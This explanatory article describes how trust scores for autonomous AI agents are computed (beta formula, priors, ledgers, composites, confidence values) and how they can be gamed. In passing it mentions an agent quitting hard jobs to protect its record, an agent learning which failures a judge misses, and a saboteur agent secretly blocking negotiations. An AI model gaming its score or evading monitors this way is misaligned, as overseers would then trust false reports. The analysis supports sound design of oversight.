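# Behavioural trust scores for autonomous agents: how they are computed from observation counts, and how they can be inflated or gamed

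## What a behavioural trust score is and why agents are given one

A behavioural trust score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that estimates how well an autonomous agent will behave, based on its past behaviour. An agent is software that acts on its own towards a goal. Most agents today are language models with tools that let them search the web, run code, make payments or take jobs from other agents. Dignum and Dignum (2025) point out in *Agentifying Agentic AI* that when an agent does something unwanted, other agents may act on the result, and the user may not notice until many steps later.

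People want to know beforehand how far to rely on an agent. A company that runs one has to set its permissions, such as the largest refund it may issue without human approval. A client in an online market may have to choose among a dozen agents it has never used. An agent with a large job may hire other agents for parts of it, which Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, expect to become far more common. The relying party is whoever uses the score to make a decision. The computer scientist Jøsang (2009) describes the relying party as dependent and the other side as holding the power, with an interest in presenting its competence and honesty favourably. That interest causes much of the trouble with trust scores.

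The relying party can be a program. In the game used in *Trust Between AI Agents* (2026), language-model agents could pay a coin to check a partner's answer, or skip the check and risk a fatal mistake. They checked far less often when the partner had been reliably right than when it had no history, but a single early failure largely eliminated this reduction in checking.

### Why proof of identity is not enough

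An agent can identify itself with a credential, a signed digital statement of which agent it is, whom it acts for and what that party has authorised it to do. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps the credential separate from any claim about how reliable the agent is, for a reason that predates AI agents. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) explains that authentication and access control protect the owner of a resource from unauthorised users, but do not protect a customer from being deceived by a properly registered seller.

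*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) describes two agents with identical credentials issued by the same person. One went live yesterday. The other has completed 200 sessions over three months, reaching its goals and asking for human help at sensible moments. Because their credentials are identical, the authorisation system treats them alike. The paper is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the IETF (the body behind most internet protocols) and which lapses after six months unless renewed. Another Internet-Draft, *NBTP* (2026), likewise criticises existing authorisation schemes in general for fixing trust at the moment of authentication and leaving it unchanged until somebody revokes it.

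An agent's identity, permissions and behavioural record are therefore separate, and any one of them can be good while another is bad. Hood (2026), in *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification*, insists on this and gives the examples of an agent with a cryptographically verified identity and a score of 0.30, and an agent with an unverified affiliation and a score of 0.85. But Hood also includes "provenance", which covers how the agent proved its identity at registration, in the score, and recommends that a low provenance value lower the whole score. An issuer who followed that advice would rarely give an unverified agent 0.85, and a relying party would be wrong to read the resulting score as a summary of conduct alone.

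*AI Identity* (2026) deliberately merges identity with behaviour, treating identity as a running estimate of how closely an agent's actions match what it declares. This detects an agent that lies about itself but not one that honestly declares a job and then does it badly, so a separate record of outcomes is still needed.

### Two agents and six terms

Suppose two agents book business travel. Clients judged all 5 of agent A's jobs good, and 194 of agent B's 200. Each job is an observation, meaning a recorded and judged piece of behaviour. In other systems, an observation is a whole session or a single tool call. A trust score is a number computed from the observations. The simplest score, good outcomes divided by all outcomes, ranks A first, with 100% to B's 97%.

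Most people would hire B, and on this evidence they'd be right. An agent that fails one job in five still has about a one-in-three chance of completing its first five without a mistake, but a negligible chance of completing 194 out of 200 jobs. A's five successes could therefore come from an excellent agent or a lucky mediocre one, while B's record makes a mediocre agent very unlikely.

For this reason a score usually comes with a confidence value, a second number or label for how much evidence supports it. Ten interactions give more certainty than one (Lim, Kang and colleagues, 2021, *On the Trust and Trust Modelling for the Future Fully-Connected Digital World*). This value is different from the confidence that Sato's system also records, which is how confident the agent says it is before each action. The system marks the agent down for overconfidence, so that measure describes the agent's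 behaviour rather than how much of it has been observed.

A minimum count is the number of observations below which the system hides a score, flags it or refuses to act on it. Sato sets it at 20 sessions. If each booking counts as a session, agent A would carry a low-confidence flag, and the system could not recommend giving it more authority, even with a perfect record.

A new agent has no success ratio, because zero divided by zero is undefined. Designers therefore start with a prior, an assumption about the agent made before any observation. They usually write it as imaginary good and bad outcomes added to the real ones. The beta formula in *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) does this and starts every new agent at a neutral 0.5. Sato recommends the same starting value, and Hood allows anything from 0.40 to 0.60. The neutral starting value is a convention. An agent that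 nobody has tried and one that has failed 100 jobs in 200 can both score near 0.5, and only the confidence value distinguishes them.

A new agent gets little work because it has no record, which leaves it little chance to build one. This is known as the cold start problem. Sato describes it inside a company, where a cautious manager gives a new agent narrow permissions pending a review that may never happen. Jøsang and Ismail had already seen the problem among new online merchants and found that most rating sites did little about it. The exception they found was a Consumer Reports service whose staff made test purchases, in effect paying for the first observations. Jøsang mentions a cheaper remedy from the economist Tadelis, in which a member of a group inherits the group's reputation until it has its own. An agent's group might be everything its developer has released, but this is fair only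 to the extent that the developer's agents resemble each other.

### From auction ratings to agent registries

Online auction sites, eBay above all, were the first to publish scores of this kind. eBay simply added up the ratings, and the weaknesses showed early. Almost all eBay ratings were positive, and buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were correlated, which Yu and Singh (2002), in *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce*, took as a sign that users returned favours and retaliated. Jøsang and Ismail describe how three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805; two of them had built good ratings by praising each other and making honest sales first. Meanwhile, researchers were developing better ways to calculate scores. Zacharia and Maes (2000), in *Trust Management Through Reputation Mechanisms*, designed scores for electronic communities whose members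 had never met. By 2002 researchers were also studying reputation among software agents. *Robustness of Reputation Based Trust* (2002), presented at a multi-agent conference in Bologna that July, dealt with agents that choose partners by prior knowledge, their own experience and other agents' ratings. Jøsang and Ismail published their formula the same summer as a statistical replacement for scoring rules that were mostly intuitive.

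Language-model agents brought the problem back. Dignum and Dignum, multi-agent researchers, complained in late 2025 that the new systems mostly treated each interaction as the first, with no memory of a counterpart's past behaviour. That was already changing. ERC-8004, a 2025 proposal, puts registries of agents and of clients' feedback on the Ethereum blockchain. A registry draft called ANSv2, with authors at GoDaddy, Cisco and elsewhere, ties agents to internet domain names. The vendor AgentLair (2026) quotes it as covering only identity ("Who are you?") and leaving behavioural scoring to separate layers. Several 2026 drafts try to supply those layers, including Sato's, Hood's and Sharif's *ATTP*, which proposes five progressive levels of trust. Each is a single-author proposal, and Hood describes the computation method in the AGTP draft as a placeholder.

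### Prediction, permission and feeling

People use the word "trust" for at least three things, and a good many arguments about trust scores come from mixing them up.

Trust can mean a prediction, which Jøsang calls reliability trust. Following the sociologist Diego Gambetta, he defines it as the subjective probability that somebody will perform an action on which one's own welfare depends. Trust can also mean permission. In computer security a "trusted" user is often just an authorised one, and more generally, trusting an agent with something means letting it go ahead. Jøsang calls the choice to do so decision trust. He illustrates this with a fire drill in which people must abseil from a third-floor window on an old, worn rope. Most would refuse, but in a real fire with no other way out, the same people would use it. Their estimate of whether the rope will hold is the same, but the alternative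 is much worse.

Similarly, a client might let travel agent A book a refundable train ticket but not flights for forty people, without changing its mind about A. Jøsang cites an argument by Falcone and Castelfranchi that some possible losses are so large that a person may reasonably decline however small the chance of failure. Tomašev and colleagues make the same distinction with different labels. They define reputation as an agent's public, verifiable history, and trust as the private threshold that a particular client sets for a particular task. The trust score, as defined above, measures reputation in this sense. Sharif's ATTP, despite the word "Trust" in its full name, is used to decide whether an agent should be allowed to take a particular action, of a particular size, with a particular counterparty, at that moment.

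Trust can also be something a person feels. The economist Oliver Williamson, whom Jøsang discusses, wanted to reserve the word for this sense, for relationships such as love in which people don't monitor each other closely and forgive failures. He thought the notions of reliability, utility and risk were enough for business dealings. The feeling still matters for products. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a judge uses the conversation so far to estimate how much a user would trust an agent, and understandability is one of the things the judge rates. An agent could presumably improve that rating by explaining itself well, without failing less often.

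A trust score estimates only the first of these, the prediction. Dignum and Dignum object even to this, because a language model's past results don't guarantee future ones. In their example, an agent that has booked sensible conference flights may next time book the return for the morning of the last day because that flight was on sale. This is a sound argument against reading 97% as a promise, but a weaker one against reading it as a frequency, since agent B's six failures are already in the count and may well include bookings like that one. For the frequency to be a useful prediction, the next jobs must resemble the earlier ones and the agent must still be the same agent. The second condition is less likely to hold for software than for people. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) lists model updates and easy replacement of identities among the things that weaken the link between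 an agent and its past conduct.

### From record to decision

Hood compares agent trust scoring to consumer credit. A person has an identifier, bureaus gather evidence about payments, a proprietary formula turns the evidence into a score, and a lender decides whether to lend. Different bureaus can score the same person differently. For agents, the process has six steps, and a different party may be responsible for each.

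1. Record. Somebody, or some system, writes down what the agent did. Sato uses a signed log that the agent cannot alter, while a marketplace depends on clients bothering to report. The record may cover only the final result or, at more expense, the steps on the way.

2. Judge. A person or a rule marks each recorded item as good, bad or something between. Under Sato's rules a session that reaches its goal counts in the agent's favour, one whose authorisation runs out first counts mildly against it, and one that ends in a policy violation counts strongly against it. Judgements like these can misfire. If an agent asks a human for approval and gets it in under 30 seconds, Sato's default is a mild mark against the agent for raising something trivial. A hurried human who approves without reading would produce the same mark.

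3. Count. The judgements become tallies: 5 good and 0 bad for agent A, 194 and 6 for agent B. The tallies leave out how hard the jobs were and what the six failures cost.

4. Score. A formula turns the tallies into a number. Sato computes five, for different aspects of conduct, and then a weighted average, on the ground that an agent which finishes its work but is overconfident needs different handling from one that is well calibrated but often has to undo its own decisions. Hood leaves the formula to whoever issues the score, and accepts that two issuers may give the same agent different numbers.

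5. Confidence. A second calculation, or just a threshold such as Sato's 20 sessions, grades the amount of evidence.

6. Decision. The relying party sets the score and the confidence value against what is at stake. Hood mentions a common pattern in which requests from agents above some threshold go through and the rest go to a human reviewer. Sato lets operators automate cuts in an agent's authority but requires a human to approve every increase.

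## Turning counts into a score

The tallies for travel agents A and B already reflect a decision to count jobs rather than some other unit. Suppose a third travel agent, C, handles 40 sessions in one week, each with about 25 tool calls (fare searches, seat checks, payments), for a total of 1,000 calls. Twelve calls fail, and three sessions end without a usable itinerary. Ten clients leave a rating, and two of them complain. C's success rate can correctly be reported as 98.8% by tool call, 92.5% by session or 80% by client rating.

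Counting successful calls overstates the reliability of an agent that works in long chains, because one bad call can spoil everything after it. If each call succeeded 99% of the time and a session needed all 25 of its calls to succeed, only about 78% of sessions would succeed. C did better than that because it recovered from most of its failed calls, and a session count includes those recoveries. Client ratings come closest to measuring what a relying party cares about, but three-quarters of C's clients left none. Those who do rate may also be unrepresentative, either because they are mostly satisfied, as on eBay, or because they rate only to complain.

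Existing systems count different things. kavachOS's *Trust scoring*, the documentation for a system that manages agents' permissions, counts tool calls. Sato counts sessions for one part of the score, single actions for another and requests for human help for a third. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) describes AgentTrust, a tool that generates test requests from what an agent declares it can do, instead of waiting for real work. A weather agent might get a question about the weather in Paris, a request to schedule a meeting (which it should refuse), and a question about how much snow Boston had last winter, which sounds like weather but falls outside a declared job of looking up current conditions. Violations cluster around near misses like the Boston question, so a test with few near misses would make the agent look better.

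The score also depends on which events the system leaves out. AgentTrust ignores errors in the services behind an agent's tools. If nine of C's twelve failed calls were airline servers timing out, ignoring them would raise its call success rate to 99.7%. Sato similarly lets people exempt a reversed action when something external, such as the weather, forced the reversal. These exemptions are sensible, but they let whoever applies them change the score. Sessions that the agent closes early are harder to handle. Sato marks them neutral. If an implementer drops neutral sessions from the count, an agent can protect its record by quitting difficult jobs. If they stay in the total, a sensible withdrawal lowers the score as a failure would.

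### Who decides that an outcome was good

Rules, people and other models can all judge an agent's actions, and they make different mistakes. Rules are consistent, but they catch only what somebody thought to write down. kavachOS counts a call as a success if the permission checks allowed it, so a permitted payment to the wrong hotel counts as a success.

A score that treats every approval as a good outcome doesn't account for reviewers getting tired. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid testers who approved or refused a coding agent's actions. Partway through each session, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic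 was arguing for the automated check, and the testers weren't working on their own projects. People reviewing actions on their own projects may do better than 13.6%. Still, the decline over a session is a reason to discount approvals that come late in a long run of them.

Designers increasingly use models as judges. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), GPT-4o checks the record of a run against a list of constraints, quotes the evidence for each violation and grades the violation low, medium, high or critical. The judge may have the same blind spots as the agent, a risk Red Hat acknowledges in its own tool. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) compared five models using one of the five as the only judge.

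Model judges can also be too lenient. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026), five language-model agents negotiated twenty deals in a row while one of them secretly tried to prevent any agreement. After each negotiation, the agents counted good and bad behaviour by each of the others, and a version of the beta formula explained below turned the counts into scores. In the main experiment, the honest agents reached 0.75 to 0.80. The saboteur stayed between 0.42 and 0.51, close to its starting value of 0.5, because the others reported far less bad behaviour by the saboteur than good behaviour by one another. The scores were still useful for ranking, since they put the saboteur last in about nine assessments out of ten, but a relying party that accepted anyone above 0.4 would have accepted the saboteur.

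If the judge's error rates are known, simple arithmetic corrects for them. Suppose a monitor reports 20 failures per 1,000 jobs, for a raw score of 0.98, but catches only 60% of failures. Then 20 is 60% of the real number, which is about 33, and the true success rate is 0.967. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general formula, which comes from work on imperfect tests:

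true rate = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Specificity here is the share of bad outcomes that the judge marks as bad, which is 0.6 in the example. Sensitivity is the share of good outcomes that it marks as good. The example assumes a sensitivity of 1, meaning no false alarms, which gives 0.58 / 0.60 = 0.967.

False alarms change the estimate a great deal. If the monitor wrongly flags 1% of good jobs, the formula gives 0.58 / 0.59 = 0.983, or 17 failures per 1,000 jobs. If it wrongly flags 2%, the formula gives exactly 1, and all 20 reports are false alarms. So 20 reported failures could mean 33 real ones, 17 or none, depending on the false-alarm rate. When failures are rare, nearly all jobs are good, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce as many flags as the real failures do.

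To find the two rates, an operator has people re-mark a sample of outcomes. In one example, Lee and colleagues needed about 200 such cases to get the uncertainty in the corrected rate below 0.1, which is much wider than the gap between 0.967 and 0.983. For very reliable agents, the correction therefore mostly shows how little can be concluded from the raw score. The correction still works if the agent's true success rate moves away from the sample's, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. Those error rates would change if the agent learned which failures the judge misses. An operator also can't expect to eliminate the judge's errors, since *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) cites several studies in which judges remained inaccurate after better prompting and after further training on human labels.

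### The beta formula

The success ratio, or plain mean, gave agent A a perfect score of 1 from five jobs. Jøsang and Ismail's beta formula avoids this.

The agent has an unknown chance p of doing its next job well. The uniform prior treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before there is any evidence.

The next step is to weight each value of p by the probability that an agent with that p would produce the record. If jobs are independent, the probability of a particular sequence of r good and s bad outcomes is pʳ(1 − p)ˢ. For A, with five good outcomes and none bad, this is p⁵. An agent with p = 0.9 would produce A's record 59% of the time and an agent with p = 0.5 only 3% of the time, so 0.9 gets about 19 times as much weight as 0.5.

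The score is the average of p under these weights. For A, that is the integral of p × p⁵ (1/7) divided by the integral of p⁵ (1/6), which gives 6/7, or 0.857.

For any r and s, the integral of pʳ(1 − p)ˢ from 0 to 1 is r! s! / (r + s + 1)!. Putting r + 1 in place of r for the top half of the division and cancelling leaves

score = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

B's 194 good and 6 bad outcomes give 195/202, or 0.965, so B now ranks above A. The weighted curve is a beta distribution, hence the name. *Trust beyond reputation* (2011) describes the update as starting from a beta distribution with both parameters at 1, then adding the successes to one and the failures to the other. The extra 1 in the numerator is one imaginary good outcome, and the extra 2 in the denominator is that outcome plus one imaginary bad one.

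Jøsang and Ismail work through an example with seven good outcomes and one bad, which scores 8/10. They mistakenly describe 0.8 as the most likely value, but it is the curve's average. The most likely value is the curve's peak, 7/8, which is also the observed share of good outcomes. The peak and the average are nearly the same for long records, but for agent A the peak is 1 and the average is 0.857.

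A system can combine records from two clients by adding their counts, in any order. A mixed outcome, such as a late but usable itinerary, can add 0.5 to both the good count and the bad count, and an expensive job can add more than a cheap one. Some systems also weight each rating by who gave it, a method that *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* (2026) writes as a weighted average. If two barely known clients with weight 0.2 each are happy and one established client with weight 1 is not, the weighted average is 0.29, compared with 0.67 if all three ratings counted equally.

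The derivation assumed independent jobs, so counting the same report twice, or treating 25 calls in one session as 25 separate pieces of evidence, makes a score move faster than it should. The formula also only partly corrects for short records. After 27 successes in a row, A would score 28/29, or 0.966, and overtake B, whose record is seven times as long. A confidence value is needed to show that A's score rests on less evidence.

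### Choosing the prior

A designer can add any number of imaginary outcomes. With a good ones and b bad ones, the score becomes (r + a) / (r + s + a + b), and a + b is roughly how many real jobs it takes to outweigh the prior. The same two agents come out like this:

| Prior | Imaginary good, bad | Agent A (5 of 5) | Agent B (194 of 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain mean) | 0, 0 | 1.000 | 0.970 |
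| Uniform | 1, 1 | 0.857 | 0.965 |
| Neutral but stronger | 10, 10 | 0.600 | 0.927 |
| Pessimistic | 1, 9 | 0.400 | 0.929 |
| Optimistic | 18, 2 | 0.920 | 0.964 |

Changing the prior moves B's score by about four points, while A's can be almost anything. The prior makes up most of a new agent's score, so it should be justified more carefully than it usually is. Ideally it would come from data. If a developer's earlier agents succeeded on 90% of their jobs, the optimistic row represents that success rate and gives it the weight of 20 jobs. *Trust beyond reputation* allows this sort of calculation by defining the score for groups as well as for individuals.

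Some designers choose a low starting value for a different reason, to deter agents from changing identity. Sporas, one of the scoring systems that Zacharia and Maes designed, starts newcomers at the minimum, and *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) explains that this makes the change unprofitable. Honest newcomers then take longer to earn a high score. Under the uniform prior, a new agent needs 8 successes in a row to reach 0.9, and under the pessimistic prior in the table it needs 80.

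### Points ledgers

Many products start each agent at a fixed number of points and then add or subtract, rather than estimating a probability. eBay's summed ratings were a simple version of this. Microsoft's open-source software for governing agents scores trust from 0 to 1,000, with five tiers (Microsoft, 2026). A score of 700 out of 1,000 on a points scale need not mean that the agent succeeds 70% of the time.

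kavachOS starts agents at 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. An agent gains 1 point per 100 successful calls, up to 25 points, and a bonus for age. It loses 5 points for every denied call and 10 for every attempt to gain privileges it doesn't have. One denial therefore cancels 500 successful calls, and after 2,500 successful calls an agent has nothing more to gain from good work.

The ledger subtracts points for the number of denials and ignores their rate, so an agent that is denied less often can get a lower score. If two agents both get the 10-point age bonus, one with 10 denials in 100,000 calls scores 50 + 25 − 50 + 10 = 35, and one with 3 denials in 300 calls scores 50 + 2 − 15 + 10 = 47. The first agent is denied once in 10,000 calls and the second once in 100, yet the first is in the "limited" level, where kavachOS recommends stricter rate limits, and the second is in "standard".

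The top published level starts at 95, but the formula can't produce more than 90, even if an agent collects both age bonuses. No level covers scores from 80 to 94. The documentation's worked example puts a score of 62 in the "standard" level, although the table beside it places 60 to 79 in "trusted". Developers should rewrite the thresholds before using these levels to control real permissions.

*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) uses a ledger to score the tools that agents call when they manage telecoms networks. Every tool starts at 100 and loses points according to the type and severity of each problem. In the worked example, a change in behaviour with severity 60 and weight 0.3 takes off 18 points, a performance drop takes off 10 and a small anomaly takes off 3. The tool ends at 69, just under the monitoring threshold of 70. A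 simple sum makes it easier for companies that don't share a system to agree on how a score came about than a Bayesian or neural method would. It also keeps one misconfiguration from driving the score to zero. The drawback is that even an anomaly of the highest severity, with a weight of 0.2, takes only 20 points off a clean record and leaves the tool at 80, well above the monitoring threshold.

### Averaging several scores

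A composite score is a weighted average of several scores. Sato's draft builds one from the five below, which it calls dimensions. The last column describes an invented agent.

| Dimension | Default weight | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 0.30 | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches which of its actions the policy system permits | 0.95 |
| Judgement | 0.25 | Whether it asks for human help at the right moments | 0.90 |
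| Effectiveness | 0.20 | How many sessions reach their goal, with extra credit for long ones | 0.95 |
| Precision | 0.15 | How rarely it has to undo its own actions | 0.00 |
| Adaptability | 0.10 | Whether it adjusts after a refusal | 0.80 |

Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives a composite of 0.285 + 0.225 + 0.19 + 0 + 0.08 = 0.78. An agent that scored 0.78 on every dimension would have the same composite.

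Sato computes precision as 1 − (reversal rate / 5%), with a floor at zero, so an agent that reverses 2% of its actions gets 0.6 and one that reverses 5% gets 0. The invented agent might therefore serve its clients well in every other respect and still score zero for precision because it undoes one booking step in twenty, which gets expensive with non-refundable fares. A client buying such fares couldn't see this from the composite score. Sato advises choosing by the dimension that matters for the task, which here would be precision.

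The weights are also debatable. Sato gives self-assessment the most weight, arguing that it is the most useful signal for tuning the operator's access policy. That is a good reason for an operator, but a relying party wants to know which dimension best predicts failures, and that may be a different one. Swapping the weights of self-assessment and precision would lower the invented agent's composite from 0.78 to 0.64. Operators may change the weights, but they have to record which ones they used. The scoring rules also give events labels such as "strongly negative" but don't assign numbers to most of those labels, so two implementers could get different dimension scores from the same log.

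The draft forbids using the composite as the sole basis for any automated change in an agent's authority, but it also requires the system to recommend reducing that authority when inactivity has pulled the composite below a threshold. An operator who automated that reduction would be acting on the composite alone.

### One grave violation among a thousand successes

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 trivial fare lookups and then emails a client's passport scan to a stranger. Its plain mean is 1,000/1,001, or 0.999, and the beta formula gives 0.998. The agent would have the same scores if its one failure had been getting a seat preference wrong, because both formulas count failures without weighing how serious they are.

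The most direct fix is to count the violation more heavily. If the leak counts as 100 bad outcomes, the beta score falls to 1,001/1,102, or 0.908, and if it counts as 1,000, to 0.5. Successes can also count for less. Jøsang and Ismail suggest weighting feedback by the value of the transaction, so that negligible transactions don't dominate. If each lookup counts as 0.01 and the leak as 10, the score is 11/22, again 0.5. With either method, the score no longer predicts how often the agent succeeds, since the agent that scores 0.908 still does what it should in more than 99.9% of its actions.

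Whoever sets the weights has little evidence to go on. Anthropic graded harm from 0 to 10, with 0 for harms such as overwriting a scratch file, 7 for harms such as deleting rows from a production database, and 10 for irreversible damage across a company. This scale ranks harms by severity, but it doesn't settle how many minor harms should count as much as one serious harm.

In *Compliance as a Trust Metric*, Wu and Konstantinidis (2026) try to calculate severity from the record. For each broken rule, they measure how many records were involved, how many kinds of data, and how much time passed between the first violation and the last. They convert each measure to a value between 0 and 1, raise it to an exponent that acts as its weight, multiply the three results together, and scale the product by how critical the rule is. Multiplying is meant to keep the penalty for trivial incidents small,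 since a low value on any measure lowers the whole product. But a violation that happens only once has a duration of 0, which makes the product 0 as long as duration has any weight. Taken literally, the formula would give the passport leak a severity of 0, so an implementer would need to set a minimum value for duration.

Other designers override the average when certain scores are low. Nag and colleagues combine ten scores, each from 0 to 100, and give security a weight of only 0.08, so an agent with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would average 92. To prevent this, they cap the total at 30 whenever security or either of two other scores is 29.9 or below. But if every other score is 100, a security score of 30 gives a total of 94.4, while a score of 29.9 gives 30. A tenth of a point from a model judge is weak justification for so large a drop.

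*GroundEval* (2026) reduces an agent's score according to the share of its tool calls that break a rule. If half the calls break a rule, the score falls to a quarter of its value. This penalises frequent violations heavily, but because the penalty depends on the rate, one violation in 1,000 calls has almost no effect, however serious it is.

Red Hat's scoring rule is the strictest. If an agent uses an undeclared tool even once in the whole test, its trust score becomes zero, because Red Hat reasons that none of its other results can then be relied on. Using a declared tool for a request outside the agent's job only halves the score for that request. Setting the whole score to zero for one violation makes false alarms far more harmful. If a check wrongly flags one clean action in 1,000, an agent with 1,000 clean actions has a 63% chance of at least one false flag, and therefore of scoring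 zero. This kind of veto therefore works better for violations that a log can establish with little doubt, such as a call to a tool outside a fixed list, than for violations that a model has to judge from a conversation.

A relying party can also check for grave violations separately, without changing the average. In Sato, a strongly negative event in the past 30 days, such as a session that ended in a policy violation, blocks any recommendation to give the agent more authority, however high its five scores are.

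## Turning counts into a confidence value

An agent with one good outcome in two jobs and an agent with 100 good outcomes in 200 jobs both have a plain mean of 0.5. The beta formula also gives both 0.5, since 2/4 and 101/202 are equal. Wang, Hang and Singh (2011), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Maintaining Trust Based on Evidence*, use this pair to show why a trust value needs two numbers, a probability and a certainty.

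A client with a single job to hand out needs only the score to choose between the two agents, because on this evidence each has an even chance of doing the job well. The difference in the number of observations matters when the client can learn from the result. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time would do exactly one of its first two jobs well 18% of the time, but it would practically never succeed in only 100 of 200. The first agent may therefore turn out to be excellent, and the second almost certainly won't. One more success would raise the first agent's beta score to 0.6 and the second's only to 0.502. A client with many cheap bookings ahead has much more reason to try the first agent than the second.

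A confidence value expresses this difference as a number. Researchers have several formulas for it, and applying them to travel agents A (5 good jobs out of 5) and B (194 out of 200) shows how far the formulas differ. As before, r is the number of good outcomes, s is the number of bad ones, and n is their total.

### The weight of the prior

Subjective logic is a method for reasoning with incomplete evidence that Jøsang has developed since the 1990s. It turns an agent's tallies into three numbers that add up to 1:

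belief = r / (n + 2)

disbelief = s / (n + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (n + 2)

For A, belief is 5/7, disbelief is 0 and uncertainty is 2/7, or 0.286. For B, belief is 0.960, disbelief is 0.030 and uncertainty is 0.010. An agent with no history has an uncertainty of 1.

The 2 is the number of imaginary outcomes in the beta formula, so the uncertainty equals the prior's weight in the score. A's score of 0.857 is 5/7 of its observed success rate of 1 plus 2/7 of the neutral starting value of 0.5. More than a quarter of the weight in A's score comes from an assumption, compared with 1% in B's. If the prior had 20 imaginary outcomes, 20 would replace the 2, and A's uncertainty on the same record would be 20/25, or 0.8. Two systems' uncertainty values are therefore comparable only if their priors use the same number of imaginary outcomes.

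Subjective logic also has a rule for second-hand evidence, which *A Survey on Quantitative Modeling of Trust in Online Social Networks* calls discounting. The relying party multiplies the reported belief and disbelief by its own belief in the source, and adds whatever this removes to the uncertainty. Suppose a client's belief in a marketplace is 0.5, and the marketplace reports B's record. Belief in B falls to 0.480, disbelief falls to 0.015, and uncertainty rises to 0.505. That much uncertainty corresponds to about two observations, so 200 jobs reported by a half-trusted source count for as much as two that the client saw for itself. The equivalent would never exceed two, however many jobs the marketplace reported. This limit is reasonable if the client suspects that the marketplace is either accurate or worthless, because more reports from the same source would not help the client tell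 which.

### A range of plausible success rates

Statisticians usually express this kind of doubt as an interval. A 95% interval contains the success rates that are reasonably consistent with the record, and its lower end is the lower bound. The textbook method takes the observed success rate, m, and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(m(1 − m)/n). A succeeded at all five of its jobs, so m is 1, the standard error is 0, and the interval runs from 1 to 1, as if five successes proved that A never fails.

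The interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927 avoids this by computing the standard error from each candidate success rate instead of from the observed one. A candidate p stays in the interval if m is within 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of it. Solving for the lowest such p gives

lower bound = (m + z²/2n − z√(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. Putting a plus sign in front of the square root gives the upper end. For a perfect record the lower bound simplifies to n / (n + z²), which for A is 5/8.84, or 0.566. A's interval therefore runs from 0.566 to 1, and B's from 0.936 to 0.986.

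The formula is an approximation, and it sets A's lower bound somewhat too high. An agent with a true success rate of 0.566 would complete five jobs in a row 5.8% of the time, but at the lower bound of a 95% interval that probability should be only 2.5%. An exact calculation gives A a lower bound of 0.478.

The width of the interval, 0.434 for A and 0.050 for B, works as a confidence value. The lower bound alone is a cautious score that combines the success rate with the amount of evidence. It keeps agents with short perfect records from overtaking agents with long good ones too early. A's beta score would pass B's after 27 successes in a row, but A's lower bound would then be only 0.875. A would need 57 successes in a row for its lower bound to pass B's, which is 0.936.

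A relying party can't tell from the lower bound how much evidence there is about a bad agent. An agent that has failed 4 jobs out of 4 has a lower bound of 0, and so does one that has failed 400 out of 400.

### The chance that the score is nearly right

In *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), a trust model for software agents that hire one another, the relying party chooses a margin of error it can tolerate, such as 0.1. The confidence value is the probability that the agent's true success rate lies within that margin of its score.

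The probability comes from the posterior density, the weighted curve behind the beta formula. For A the density is 6x⁵, where x is a possible success rate, and the chance that the true rate is below x is x⁶. A's score is 0.857, so the margin covers the range from 0.757 to 0.957, and the confidence value is 0.957⁶ − 0.757⁶, or 0.58. For B the same margin covers every rate above 0.865, and the confidence value is 1.00 to two decimal places.

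These numbers depend heavily on the margin. A's confidence value is 0.28 with a margin of 0.05, 0.58 with 0.1 and 0.92 with 0.2. B's falls to 0.57 with a margin of 0.01, about the same as A's with a margin ten times as wide. A published confidence value of this kind therefore means little without the margin. However, the relying party can choose a margin to suit the decision. A client checking whether an agent is roughly competent can use a wide one, while an insurer setting a price may need a very narrow one.

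The model also uses the confidence value to decide whether an agent should consult others. If the agent's confidence in a potential partner is below its minimum, it asks other agents for their tallies and adds them to its own. If its confidence is above the minimum, the agent relies on its own experience, which avoids the effort of asking and the risk of a false report.

### Distance from knowing nothing

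The fourth formula does without a margin. Before any evidence, the posterior density is flat, with a height of 1 everywhere between 0 and 1. Evidence raises the curve over the likely success rates and lowers it elsewhere. Wang and Singh, in *Evidence-Based Trust*, published in 2010, define certainty as half the area between the two curves:

certainty = ½ ∫ |f(x) − 1| dx

Here f is the posterior density and the integral runs from 0 to 1. The integral is halved because f has as much area above the flat line as it is missing below it.

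For A, the curve 6x⁵ crosses the flat line at x = 0.699. A's certainty is the area between the curve and the line from there to x = 1, which is 0.58. B's is 0.93. The agent with one good outcome in two has a certainty of 0.19, and the one with 100 in 200 has 0.82.

Wang and Singh explain certainty with a bin of black and white balls. Someone who knows the colour of 7 balls out of 10 and nothing about the other 3 has a certainty of 0.7 about the proportion of white balls. In this sense, certainty is the fraction of the possible knowledge that one has. With an agent there is no fixed number of balls, so the interpretation is looser, and a certainty of 0.58 isn't the probability of anything. A's TRAVOS confidence at a margin of 0.1 is also 0.58, but this is a coincidence.

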